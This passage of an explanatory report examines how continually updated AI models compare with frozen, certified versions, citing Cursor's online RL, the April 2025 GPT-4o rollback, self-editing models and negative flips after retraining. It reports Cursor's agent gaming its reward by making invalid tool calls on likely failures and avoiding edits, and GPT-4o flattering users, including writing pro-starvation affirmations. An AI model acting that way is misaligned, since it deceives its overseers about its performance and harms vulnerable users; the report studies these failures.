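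If this works as intended, the learner should need the guard less over time. The controller also recalculates its response during operation to allow for changing conditions, such as rough ground. This helps avoid relying on a backup designed for a different situation, but it makes the backup harder to verify than the fixed controller in the original simplex design.

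## Assistants and agents that are updated continually

Many AI developers think that updating a system often and monitoring it afterwards serves users better than leaving it unchanged for years. Most of them build general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. These run on language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict the next piece of a text and then to give useful answers. An agent is an assistant that also acts, for example by editing files or running programs.

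Nobody certifies general-purpose assistants under IEC 61508 or DO-178C, so a developer can replace one overnight without an assessor's approval. Such updates conflict with certification when someone wants to put the model in a vehicle, control room, cockpit or medical device.

### Language models in regulated products

A manufacturer can avoid the conflict by keeping the model away from anything that affects safety. When Tesla added the assistant Grok to its cars in July 2025, it told owners that Grok did not issue commands to the car.

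A therapy chatbot can't be separated in this way, because its answers are the treatment. In November 2025, an FDA advisory committee discussed how to assess mental health devices that use generative AI. The FDA had not authorised any by then.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise for vehicles and drones. A large model may interpret a scene or suggest a plan, but not control the machine directly. Other software checks its output wherever engineers can define what is correct, and a simplex design provides a verified backup. Along with a label such as "pedestrian", a perception model would have to report its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions in which the result is reliable. It would report "unknown" when those conditions don't hold.

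These requirements on the model's output form a written contract, which engineers would revise as the model changes. If the checks were complete, a developer could update the model fairly freely. But the proposal is a research agenda, and it leaves problems open, including how to certify a system over its lifetime.

Existing standards would probably exclude a typical assistant even if nobody ever updated it. The first issue of the aviation standard ARP6983/ED-324 covers only supervised learning, whereas OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on ideal responses and then uses reinforcement learning, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new IEC 61508 will exclude Class III software, which seems the most likely class for a large language model in a safety function.

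### Dated snapshots and moving names

Companies that build products on another company's language model usually access it over the internet and specify it by name. A dated name, such as OpenAI's "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", refers to a snapshot, a fixed set of weights. The shorter name "gpt-4o" refers to whichever snapshot OpenAI has made the default. In October 2024, OpenAI switched "gpt-4o" from the May snapshot to the August one. OpenAI announced the change, but customers using "gpt-4o" who missed the announcement got a different model without changing their code.

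People who use the ChatGPT app can't choose a snapshot. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in the app over about a year, all under the same name.

A snapshot provides a baseline for the weights, but the developer can still change the software around them. A snapshot is also available only until the developer retires it. Anthropic, for example, promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model.

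### Updates every few hours

Cursor makes a code editor and updates some of its models several times a day. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains the model on users' responses.

Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only if the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

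0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training for a higher reward also teaches the model when to show nothing. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and depends on the size of the suggestion.

The method requires frequent releases because the training calculation works only on suggestions from the current version. After each update, Cursor has to give the new version to users before it can calculate the next update. In September 2025, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The method also relies on some randomness in what the model suggests. ISO/IEC warn against this kind of exploration on dangerous equipment, but a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion.

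Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users had previously accepted 300 of 1,000 suggestions, they would now see 790 and accept about 303. The improvement is that they would reject about 210 fewer.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company could release a new version every five hours. In Cursor's own comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The post gives no margins of error for these small changes.

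Composer's training also rewarded unwanted behaviour. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. The agent learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the agent was making fewer edits.

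Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than with a simulator, because users complain when the product stops being useful. This is plausible for a coding agent, but a driving system with the same flaw might learn to hand control back to the driver just before a likely mistake, and the first complaint could come after a crash.

Cursor tests each version of Composer for serious regressions before releasing it. Composer is therefore an example of very fast freeze-and-release, with only hours between collecting the data and deploying the result.

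Frequent releases can still leave enough evidence about each version. At 400 million requests a day, Tab handles about 33 million in two hours. If a particular failure didn't occur in those 33 million requests, the 3/T rule, with requests in place of hours, would give 95% confidence that the failure happens less than once in 11 million requests. A fleet of 1,000 machines would collect evidence much more slowly.

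But this works only for failures that someone notices within two hours. If a suggestion contains a security flaw that nobody finds for six months, Cursor records the suggestion as accepted, and the training rewards it.

Yandex, a Russian technology company, updates one of its models even faster. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that chooses songs for the company's music service and receives new weights as often as every ten minutes. A listener's action typically takes 45 minutes to affect the model in use. In a test on smart speakers, Sona increased the number of active users by 4.53%, but it replaced an entire older system, so the test doesn't show how much the rapid updates contributed.

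Nobody could examine 144 versions a day, but a bad version would mostly cause minor errors, such as playing the wrong song. This is the clearest commercial example here of learning shared across a fleet.

Products sold as "continuous" or "continual" learning don't necessarily learn while in service. Datawizz (2026) offers a service called Continuous Learning that turns records of a model's use into training data, but it tests each update before a staged rollout. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual-learning feature for factory cameras that adapts to changes in production, but an engineer could use such a feature to retrain a model while the line is stopped.

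### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that it praised almost any idea and supported delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

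The update combined several changes, including newer data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how a small shift in the weighting can do this. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward and user ratings for 20%, the honest answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.66. If the main signal counts for only 70%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.69 to 0.65.

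OpenAI had checked the new version in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the behaviour felt slightly off |
| Safety tests | Focused mostly on harm by malicious users |
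| Tests for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI released the update because it gave more weight to the user trial than to the experts' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check for flattery because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up ratings, which were also part of the training reward. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and the added flattery then raises the ratings in the trial.

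OpenAI said in its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer trial might have helped, since people may enjoy praise at first but distrust it after a few days.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night, it reduced the problem without changing the weights by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday.

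The episode lasted about five days, whereas Waymo took 56 days from the first known school-bus violation to install its fix on every affected car. OpenAI runs its model on its own computers and didn't need to write a fix, because it had kept the previous version. The episode is good evidence that monitoring can lead to quick corrections. It also shows that a company that updates continually still needs frozen versions to return to.

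OpenAI promised that problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, could now block a release even if the only evidence was an expert's judgement. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. In future, it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

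### The case for models that learn from experience

Companies such as OpenAI and Cursor still decide when to release each version. Some researchers want models to keep learning while they work, as a new employee does.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI can't go far beyond people by learning only from what people have written. They want agents to learn over long periods from the measurable effects of their own actions. They also present this continual learning as a safety advantage, because a fixed system can't adapt when its hardware fails or the world changes. But they accept that people will have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts alone for long periods.

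The pitch controller for an aircraft with a damaged tail supports their point about hardware, but the F-15 flights showed that learning after a failure doesn't always help.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes a disagreement about how hard continual learning is for language models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought it might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

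*Learning on the Job* (July 2026) still described agents as running on weights that developers rarely update, and it improved their performance by adding an external memory instead. Other systems retrain the model in rounds, as in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), where the model collects experience on the user's side, a server retrains it, and the updated version is deployed to collect more.

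### Methods that update the weights

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes its own training material. The model reads a passage and lists its implications, and a short training run on the list updates the model's weights. To teach the model to write useful lists, the researchers generated five for each passage, trained a copy of the model on each, and asked the copies questions about the passage without showing it to them. They then reinforced the list that had helped most.

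Before any training on a passage, the model answered 32.7% of the questions about it correctly. Training on the passage itself raised this to only 33.5%. Training on the model's own lists raised it to 47.0%, slightly more than the 46.3% achieved with lists by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. When the model learned 200 passages together, it scored 43.8%.

The researchers also tried the method on visual puzzles, where the model chose its own training settings. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before it had learned how to choose them. But the test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had selected puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

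As the model learned one passage after another, its score on the earlier ones gradually fell. The method also needs questions with known answers to teach the model what makes a good list. A system in service rarely has such questions, and testers have the same difficulty in obtaining expected results.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's next message instead. A second model judges from this message whether the agent's last action was good or bad. If the user writes "you should have checked the file first", the second model also turns this into a hint. The system then compares the agent's choice of words with and without the hint, and adjusts the agent's weights so that it responds more as it would have with the hint.

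All this happens in the background while people use the agent, and new weights take effect only at set points. In tests with simulated users from different professions, the agent adapted to a user's preferences within about ten sessions. Real users may be less consistent than simulated ones, and some may be hostile, as Microsoft found with Tay. Satisfying users can also make a model worse, as happened with GPT-4o.

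In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) went further by having a model edit its own weights without conventional training. They gave the model access to its 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems, and a workspace for running code. The model could test its changes up to 20 times per session. At the end, the researchers' software checked the edit on separate practice problems, and the model then submitted or withdrew it.

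The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions with this final check. The best of the three submitted edits raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. That edit made the same small change to one setting in many layers, and afterwards fewer answers were cut off by the length limit. Some of the gain may therefore come from finishing more answers rather than from better mathematics.

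A smaller model, with 9 billion weights, submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems that it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't reveal any loss. Any system that chooses its own tests could make the same mistake. Even a successful edit can turn some correct answers into wrong ones. In one of the larger model's tests, 14 answers improved and four got worse.

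The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication and noted that the preprint had not yet been peer reviewed. It added that each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

One reason an assessor might still prefer these edits to ordinary training is that each is a short program that a person can read and reverse. But no one can tell how the model will now behave just from knowing exactly which numbers changed, and when an edit affects many layers, a change impact analysis can rule out little. Fan and colleagues want every new version to be evaluated for safety and confirmed by a person before use, which would make this approach a form of freeze-and-release.

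Learning on the user's own device raises a more practical problem. To save time, a language model stores intermediate results from earlier in a conversation and reuses them. *LOCAL* (2026) points out that reusing them assumes the weights haven't changed. If an update arrives during a conversation and the software keeps the old results, the next answer combines calculations from two versions of the model. An investigator with copies of both versions might still be unable to reproduce the answer with either.

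### Users who need a fixed version

Developers can reasonably argue that a fixed version also keeps its faults. A customer who had kept the April version of GPT-4o would still have a sycophantic assistant, and one who had kept an older version would have missed any later improvements. Most people who use an assistant to write emails have no test results to protect, so they lose little when it changes.

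Suppose instead that a company builds a medical product on the same model and spends six months testing the product on 1,000 patient records. If the company uses a moving name, the developer could replace the model in the fourth month, and the results would come from two different models. A dated snapshot prevents this, but if the developer retires it with 60 days' notice, the company doesn't have time to repeat the tests with a replacement.

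Ordinary users can also object to losing a version. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and so many people complained that the company soon restored the older model for paying users. Some had come to rely on the way it responded, which benchmarks would not have measured.

A manufacturer could instead choose a model whose weights are free to download, such as the one Fan and colleagues used. It could keep the same weights for as long as it liked, but would have to run the model itself and deal with any faults found later. If only the developer can run the model, the manufacturer would need a contract that keeps one snapshot available for the life of the product, which could be several years for a medical device and decades for an aircraft.

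## Does safety evidence survive retraining?

A manufacturer that retrains a model already has safety evidence about the old version. If most of that evidence still holds, the manufacturer can release updates often, and might even let the system learn in service. If none of it holds, each new version needs the full set of tests, which a manufacturer might manage once or twice a year, but not for a machine that changes every second. Engineers have a standard method for working out how much evidence still holds after a change to ordinary software.

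### Change impact analysis

In change impact analysis, engineers work out which parts of a system a change can affect, and so what they must verify again. Suppose a program that closes a valve has five modules. The first reads the pressure sensor, the second converts the signal to a pressure, the third compares that pressure with a limit, the fourth commands the valve and the fifth writes a log.

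Suppose a program has five modules, where the first reads a sensor and the fifth writes a log. If engineers change the date format in the log, they retest only the fifth module, because no other module reads the log. They also check that it can't delay the other four or overwrite their memory, and record why the old results for those four still hold. If they change the second module instead, the new values reach the third, fourth and fifth, so they retest every module except the first.

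Table A.8 of IEC 61508-3 lists the techniques for modifying software. Engineers begin with an impact analysis, then re-verify the changed module and every affected module. They can then revalidate the complete system or carry out regression validation, which repeats selected earlier tests.

In an annex to TR 5469, ISO/IEC accept every entry in this table for AI. They want developers to plan from the start for any event that could lead to a change, such as a scheduled update, an anomaly or a gradual shift in what users demand of the system. One way is to write a model change protocol, which sets out how the developer will respond to such an event. The FDA's modification protocol has a similar purpose, but the FDA describes its contents in far more detail.

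ISO/IEC consider revalidating the complete system appropriate "depending on the impact of a change", so the developer has to know the impact first. The annex doesn't explain how to determine that impact for a deep network, because it covers only Class I elements, which engineers can already develop under existing standards.

Aviation has a similar practice under DO-178C. A manufacturer that modifies approved software analyses how the change affects the requirements, data flow, control flow and timing, then re-verifies the affected parts. US regulations treat a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operational characteristics or other characteristics that affect airworthiness, and as major otherwise. If engineers change K in the pitch controller from 2 to 3, they can trace that number to one low-level requirement, a few lines of code and a few tests.

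### Why the method fails for a neural network

Suppose a network has two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and someone changes one weight in the first layer. This alters the output of one unit, which feeds all 1,000 units in the second layer, and each of those feeds every output. An engineer tracing these dependencies would find that the change can affect every output. Retraining makes this worse because it alters nearly every weight at once.

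Some tests can remain valid if engineers change only one weight. Many networks contain units that output zero when their total input is negative, and the weights on such a unit's outgoing connections then have no effect. Changing one of those weights would not alter the result of any test in which the unit had stayed at zero. But after retraining, practically every test involves some changed weight that does have an effect.

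Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) also note in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* that programmers often change only a small part of a large program, whereas most updates to a network alter weights across one or many layers.

According to ISO/IEC, engineers usually design the safety measures against different hazards in conventional software so that they don't interfere, and can test each one separately. In a trained model, however, adding data to reduce one risk affects the measures against others. For example, if a developer adds 5,000 images of steam so that a robot stops less often for steam, retraining changes the same weights that determine whether the robot stops for a person in a white coat.

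Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, conclude that developers can't do a fine-grained impact analysis of retraining and must revalidate the whole machine-learning system each time. They don't test this judgement, but the experiments below support it.

The conclusion applies to evidence about what the network does. If the new weights fit the same architecture, the program that runs them is unchanged, so earlier results on memory use and calculation time should still hold. The hazard analysis may also remain valid if the system still does the same job in the same place. A developer can repeat tests on stored images overnight, but track tests with real vehicles and months of operation without a failure are harder to replace because they can't be rerun on a computer.

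### Better on average, worse on some cases

Suppose a developer tests an old and a new model on the same 10,000 cases. The old model gets 9,500 right and the new one 9,600.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,300 | 200 |
| Old model wrong | 300 | 200 |

The new model fixes 300 of the old model's errors and makes 200 errors that the old model didn't, called negative flips. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, while the negative flip rate, which is negative flips as a share of all cases, is 2%.

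Yan, Xiong and colleagues defined the rate this way in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020). Some later researchers divide by the number of cases that the old model got right, which gives 200/9,500, or 2.1%. The two figures can differ a lot if the old model was poor. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) introduced a third measure, negative flip impact, the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips. Here it is 200 out of 400, so the old model got half of those cases right.

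According to the table, 200 of the 9,500 passes in the old test report are now wrong. An assessor can find these by rerunning the tests, but that won't reveal which untested situations have also changed from pass to fail. If the test cases are representative, about 2% of untested situations have changed this way.

A new version that misses 10 people is safer than an old one that missed 20, even if all 10 are negative flips. But flips still matter, because people adapt to a machine's known faults. If a factory has put a barrier where its robot used to miss people, and the new version misses them somewhere else, the barrier no longer helps. The flips also determine how much of the old evidence the manufacturer can still use, whether or not the total number of errors falls.

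### Experiments on image classifiers

Yan and colleagues measured negative flips on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In one comparison, two large networks, identical except for their random starting weights, each classified 78.3% of the test images correctly but differed on 10.4% of them.

They then tried to reduce the flips with a method called focal distillation. Training penalizes the new model whenever its outputs differ from the old model's, and the penalty is six times as large for images the old model got right. This encourages the new model to copy the old one's correct answers more than its mistakes.

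| Update | Overall error, old to new | Negative flip rate, ordinary training | Negative flip rate, focal distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | 30.2% to 30.3% | 6.44% | 2.35% |
| Larger network | 30.2% to 25.9% | 4.89% | 2.90% |
| Twice as much training data | 28.6% to 23.7% | 3.98% | 2.85% |
| 500 categories added to the original 500 | 19.3% to 23.7% | 8.05% | 7.07% |

The table gives the better of two variants of focal distillation for each update. In the first row, the overall error barely changed, yet about 3,200 of the 50,000 test images (6.44%) flipped. Focal distillation prevented almost two-thirds of these flips. It was much less effective when the new model had to learn new categories, and it raised the overall error in every case, by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points.

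A stronger penalty gave worse results in the first experiment. Increasing the extra weight on the old model's correct answers from 5 to 20 raised the negative flip rate to 6.94%, higher than with ordinary training, and the overall error to 33.6%.

Replacing each model with an ensemble of 16 networks and averaging their outputs worked better, reducing the negative flip rate to 1.70%. Each ensemble has 187 million weights instead of 12 million, and Yan and colleagues consider it impractical for large-scale services. It may suit a safety system better, since one machine makes far fewer decisions than a photo service with millions of users.

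Yan and colleagues also found that new models still had negative flips when training started from the old weights instead of random ones. The only way they give to guarantee no negative flips is to copy the old model, which also copies its errors.

According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues later framed updating a model as a problem in which the negative flip rate must be zero or below a chosen value. To solve it, they replaced this limit with an extra term in the training objective. The term favours fewer flips but doesn't guarantee that the model stays within the limit, so someone still has to measure the flips.

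Adding categories remains difficult because it pushes the existing ones closer together, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). A slight shift in the boundary between two categories can then overturn an answer that the old model gave with confidence. The paper proposes a way to preserve the gaps between the old categories, but notes that the model may then learn the new ones less well. This is a problem for safety systems because developers often retrain a model so that it can recognise something new.

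An update can also make a model easier to fool. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls it a robustness negative flip when an attacker can fool the new model by slightly altering an image but couldn't fool the old model that way. Developers will miss this loss if they retest only on the original images.

### Experiments on language models

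Language models also have negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared six pairs of successive open models, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, with 7 to 9 billion weights each. Five of the updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points, and the sixth, to a much stronger model, raised it by 29.

On one set of programming tasks, the old models had solved 43 to 125, and the new models failed 10 to 17 of those, so each update lost at least 8% of the tasks solved before. On a second set, the new models failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 tasks solved before, a loss of at least 5.7%.

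These numbers are small, and a correct answer can be a lucky guess, as in the forgetting experiments described earlier. The models are also small and didn't use an explicit reasoning phase, so the rates may not apply to the strongest current systems.

Sheng and Lu mainly asked whether anyone can predict the flips. If so, an engineer would know which old results to distrust and could do something like an impact analysis after all. They tried several signals, including how confident the new model was and how much its outputs differed from the old model's. For each signal, they measured how often a random flip was ranked as riskier than a random case that hadn't flipped. Guessing would get this right 50% of the time.

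On a set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence achieved 82–85% when only questions the old model was known to have answered correctly were counted. Nobody has that information in operation, and on the full set of questions the figure fell to 59–63%. Other signals worked better on harder mathematics and on programming, but none was best for every task or every update.

The researchers also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repaired some flips but also undid some improvements. Only one of the three examples they discuss had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. They chose the risk signal after seeing the results, which a manufacturer couldn't do before a release.

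### Retraining only part of the network

A developer can freeze most of a network and train only its last layer or a small added component. Evidence about the frozen part still applies to that part, but an assessor is interested in the final output, which the new weights can change for any input.

Suppose a frozen network gives one image a score of 2.0 for "person" and 1.5 for "post", and the system reports whichever category scores highest. The developer adds a "scooter" category and trains only the weights for that output. The old weights don't change, so the two old scores stay the same. But if the new output gives this image a score of 2.3, the system reports a scooter instead of a person.

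The evidence survives much better if a simple, fixed rule controls when the addition can act. For example, a car might use an added component only when a switch on the tow bar detects a trailer. All earlier tests without a trailer then remain valid, provided the switch works and the component has no other effect on the program. Such a rule restores the kind of boundary that engineers rely on in ordinary software.

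The method can be applied to large models, since developers routinely train small additions to models with billions of weights. It fails when no simple rule can separate the new situations from the old ones. For example, an addition that should act only in fog needs a fog detector, which is probably another neural network. Training only a few weights doesn't necessarily limit the damage, as the LoRA experiment described earlier showed.

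### Comparing two networks formally

Engineers can try to prove that the new network gives the same answers as the old one. Differential verification does this by analysing the difference between the two networks directly.

In a simple example, the input, x, lies between 0 and 1. The old model outputs 2x, the new model outputs 2.1x, and an alarm sounds when the output exceeds 1.8. An engineer who analysed each model separately would find output ranges of 0 to 2 and 0 to 2.1, which suggests that the outputs might differ by as much as 2.1. Subtracting one formula from the other before calculating the range shows that the difference is 0.1x, which is at most 0.1.

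The new output is therefore at most 0.1 higher than the old one and never lower. The alarm decision can change only where the old output was between 1.7 and 1.8, which corresponds to x between 0.85 and 0.9. Every old test result outside that range still holds.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents a more efficient version of this method for real networks. They had in mind a developer who validates a network, then removes some of its weights to make it smaller and perhaps retrains it. The property they propose takes the network's confidence into account and can give guarantees for large parts of the input space, whereas earlier proofs often covered only small regions around chosen inputs.

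The method assumes that the two networks should agree. This is true of a compressed copy, but a manufacturer usually retrains a model to change some of its answers. The manufacturer would have to define where the answers may change, such as on images of steam, and prove agreement everywhere else. If the new model also changes its answer for some people in fog, the proof correctly fails. When two ordinary training runs disagree on a tenth of all images, the method can prove little about their agreement.

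### Reusing a proof

Engineers can prove the same safety property for each version of the network instead of comparing the two versions. One such property is "if the other aircraft is close and straight ahead, never advise flying straight on". Ugare and colleagues built IVAN, a tool that speeds up the second proof.

The verifier first calculates a cautious bound on the network's output over all inputs the property covers. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier divides the problem into two cases, for example one where a unit is active and one where it outputs zero. It keeps dividing until it has proved every case or found an input that breaks the property. The divisions form a tree. IVAN starts with the tree from the old network, leaves out the divisions that helped little, and checks the remaining cases with the new weights. In the paper's small example, this takes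 three calculations instead of nine.

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks that classify small images, where it was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting again. On networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, it was 3.8 times as fast. They prove that the same tree works for both networks if the weight changes are small enough. Larger changes can still leave the trees similar, but the time saved is less certain. Both networks must have the same architecture.

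IVAN reuses the plan of the earlier proof, but it has to check every case again. Reusing the plan lets a manufacturer recover its evidence with less work, but only if it already had a proof. A standard ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights, while the smallest network in Yan and colleagues' experiments has roughly 900 times as many weights. Dividing on all 300 units would create more than 10⁹⁰ cases, so the verifier has to find a proof with far fewer.

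Engineers must also be able to write the property as a formula. They can do this for an aircraft's distance and direction but not for the presence of a pedestrian, which is also why perception is hard to guard.

### Tests weighted by hazard

When proof is impossible, a developer can repeat the tests and focus mostly on the dangerous cases. Suppose the 10,000 cases in the earlier example come from a robot that can make two kinds of error.

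| | Needless stops | Missed people |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's errors | 480 | 20 |
| Fixed by the new model | 295 | 5 |
| Added by the new model | 185 | 15 |
| New model's errors | 370 | 30 |

The new model still makes 100 fewer errors in total, but it misses 10 more people. If missing a person counts as much as 100 needless stops, the old model scores 2,480 and the new one 3,370, so the developer should reject the update. A stricter rule would allow no negative flips in tests with people.

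ISO/IEC's advice on test data can help a developer design such tests. Every hazardous scenario in the risk analysis should have matching data that covers all reasonable variations of the situations that cause the risk. The data should also be plentiful and diverse enough to cover the possible states of the trained system. The results should stay stable when the input varies in ways a person would consider unimportant, and checking for this might reveal some of the robustness flips that a simple rerun misses.

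These tests work for a network of any size because they examine only its answers, but they are weak on rare cases. If 300 tests with people produce no negative flips, the 3/T rule, with T counting tests instead of hours, gives 95% confidence that the flip rate for such cases is below 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 tests, and more if the developer keeps reusing them. The tests also cover only the hazards that someone has listed. A test set without stopped school buses, for example, would not have revealed the fault in Waymo's August 2025 release.

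### Carrying confidence to a new version

Operating experience is the hardest evidence to replace. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software tested. Models can predict how reliability grows as engineers fix faults, but they describe a general trend, and a particular version can be worse than the last. The document therefore calls for some road testing of every version.

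Researchers at City St George's, University of London, have studied how an autonomous vehicle's safe driving before a change can support confidence in the changed vehicle, if there is good reason to think that the change was an improvement (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022, *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*).

As a simplified example, suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the old version fails less than once in a million hours, and 90% confident that the new version is at least as safe. The chance that at least one of these judgments is wrong is at most 15%, so even before the new version has run, the assessor can be at least 85% confident that it meets the same limit.

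Failure-free operation then raises this figure. As a simplification, suppose that a good version fails exactly once in a million hours, and a bad one at a higher rate, r. The odds that the version is good, after T hours without a failure, are:

(0.85/0.15) × e^((r − 10⁻⁶)T)

To be 95% confident, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1. If a bad version would fail once in 100,000 hours, reaching those odds takes about 134,000 hours, which a fleet of 1,000 units collects in less than six days. Starting again from nothing would take 3 million hours, or 125 days. But if a bad version would fail once in 500,000 hours, it is harder to distinguish from a good one, so the assessor needs about 1.2 million hours, or 50 days.

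The saving therefore depends on how bad the assessor thinks a bad update would be. The City researchers avoid inventing such details by using conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with them.

The 90% is harder to justify. Littlewood and Strigini's formula requires eight updates in a row that are known to have been good for safety, and a higher test score doesn't prove that an update was. Suppose an old controller makes 100 dangerous errors a year and a guard catches 95 of them. The retrained controller makes only 50, but they are of an unfamiliar kind and the guard catches 40. The number of errors that get through has doubled from 5 to 10, even though the controller has improved.

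The operating records may also lack important details. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows or stops a planned manoeuvre. In their example log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes needlessly twice and fails to intervene twice. If the log recorded only the number of errors, an assessor couldn't distinguish this monitor from one that had failed to intervene all four times. They show that even an assessor who tries to use such data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

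More detailed records take more work to produce. To judge whether an intervention was needed, someone usually has to simulate what would have happened without it, as with shadow mode.

Another common mistake is to treat every hour or decision as a separate test. A thousand trips along the same dry road are closer to one test than to a thousand. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) show that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because unreliable software may still be very likely to pass a long series of similar tests. Their method lets an assessor include doubts about independence in the calculation.

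*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, applies this kind of reasoning to a staged rollout. Safe operation at each stage justifies a larger fleet, which then collects evidence faster. A manufacturer could combine this approach with confidence carried over from the previous version to decide how many vehicles should receive an update first.

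These statistical methods don't depend on the network's size because they use only the system's performance record. But they can't create strong confidence from weak evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, a researcher in the field writes that strong claims "remain hard to prove", even after work that accounts for changes to the car.

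## What does freezing cost as the world changes?

A frozen model keeps its test results, but engineers collected them under particular conditions. If those conditions change, the model can become less accurate even though its baseline stays the same. How quickly it loses accuracy determines how often a new release is worth the effort and whether learning in service could do better.

Both kinds of drift occur in houses. *Adapting to Change* (Raisch, Langtry and colleagues, 2025) studied models that predict indoor temperature so that a controller can save heating energy. A model trained in winter meets unfamiliar weather in summer, although the house is the same. This is data drift. If the owner adds insulation, the house responds differently to the same weather, which is concept drift.

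Suppose a house cools by 0.05 degrees an hour for each degree of difference between inside and outside. At 20 degrees inside and 0 outside, it loses 1 degree an hour. Insulation lowers the rate to 0.03, so the house loses 0.6 degrees an hour, but a frozen model still predicts 1. The developer could have prepared the model for summer by training it on a full year of data, but no amount of data from before the insulation would have prepared it for the new cooling rate.

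### How frozen models age

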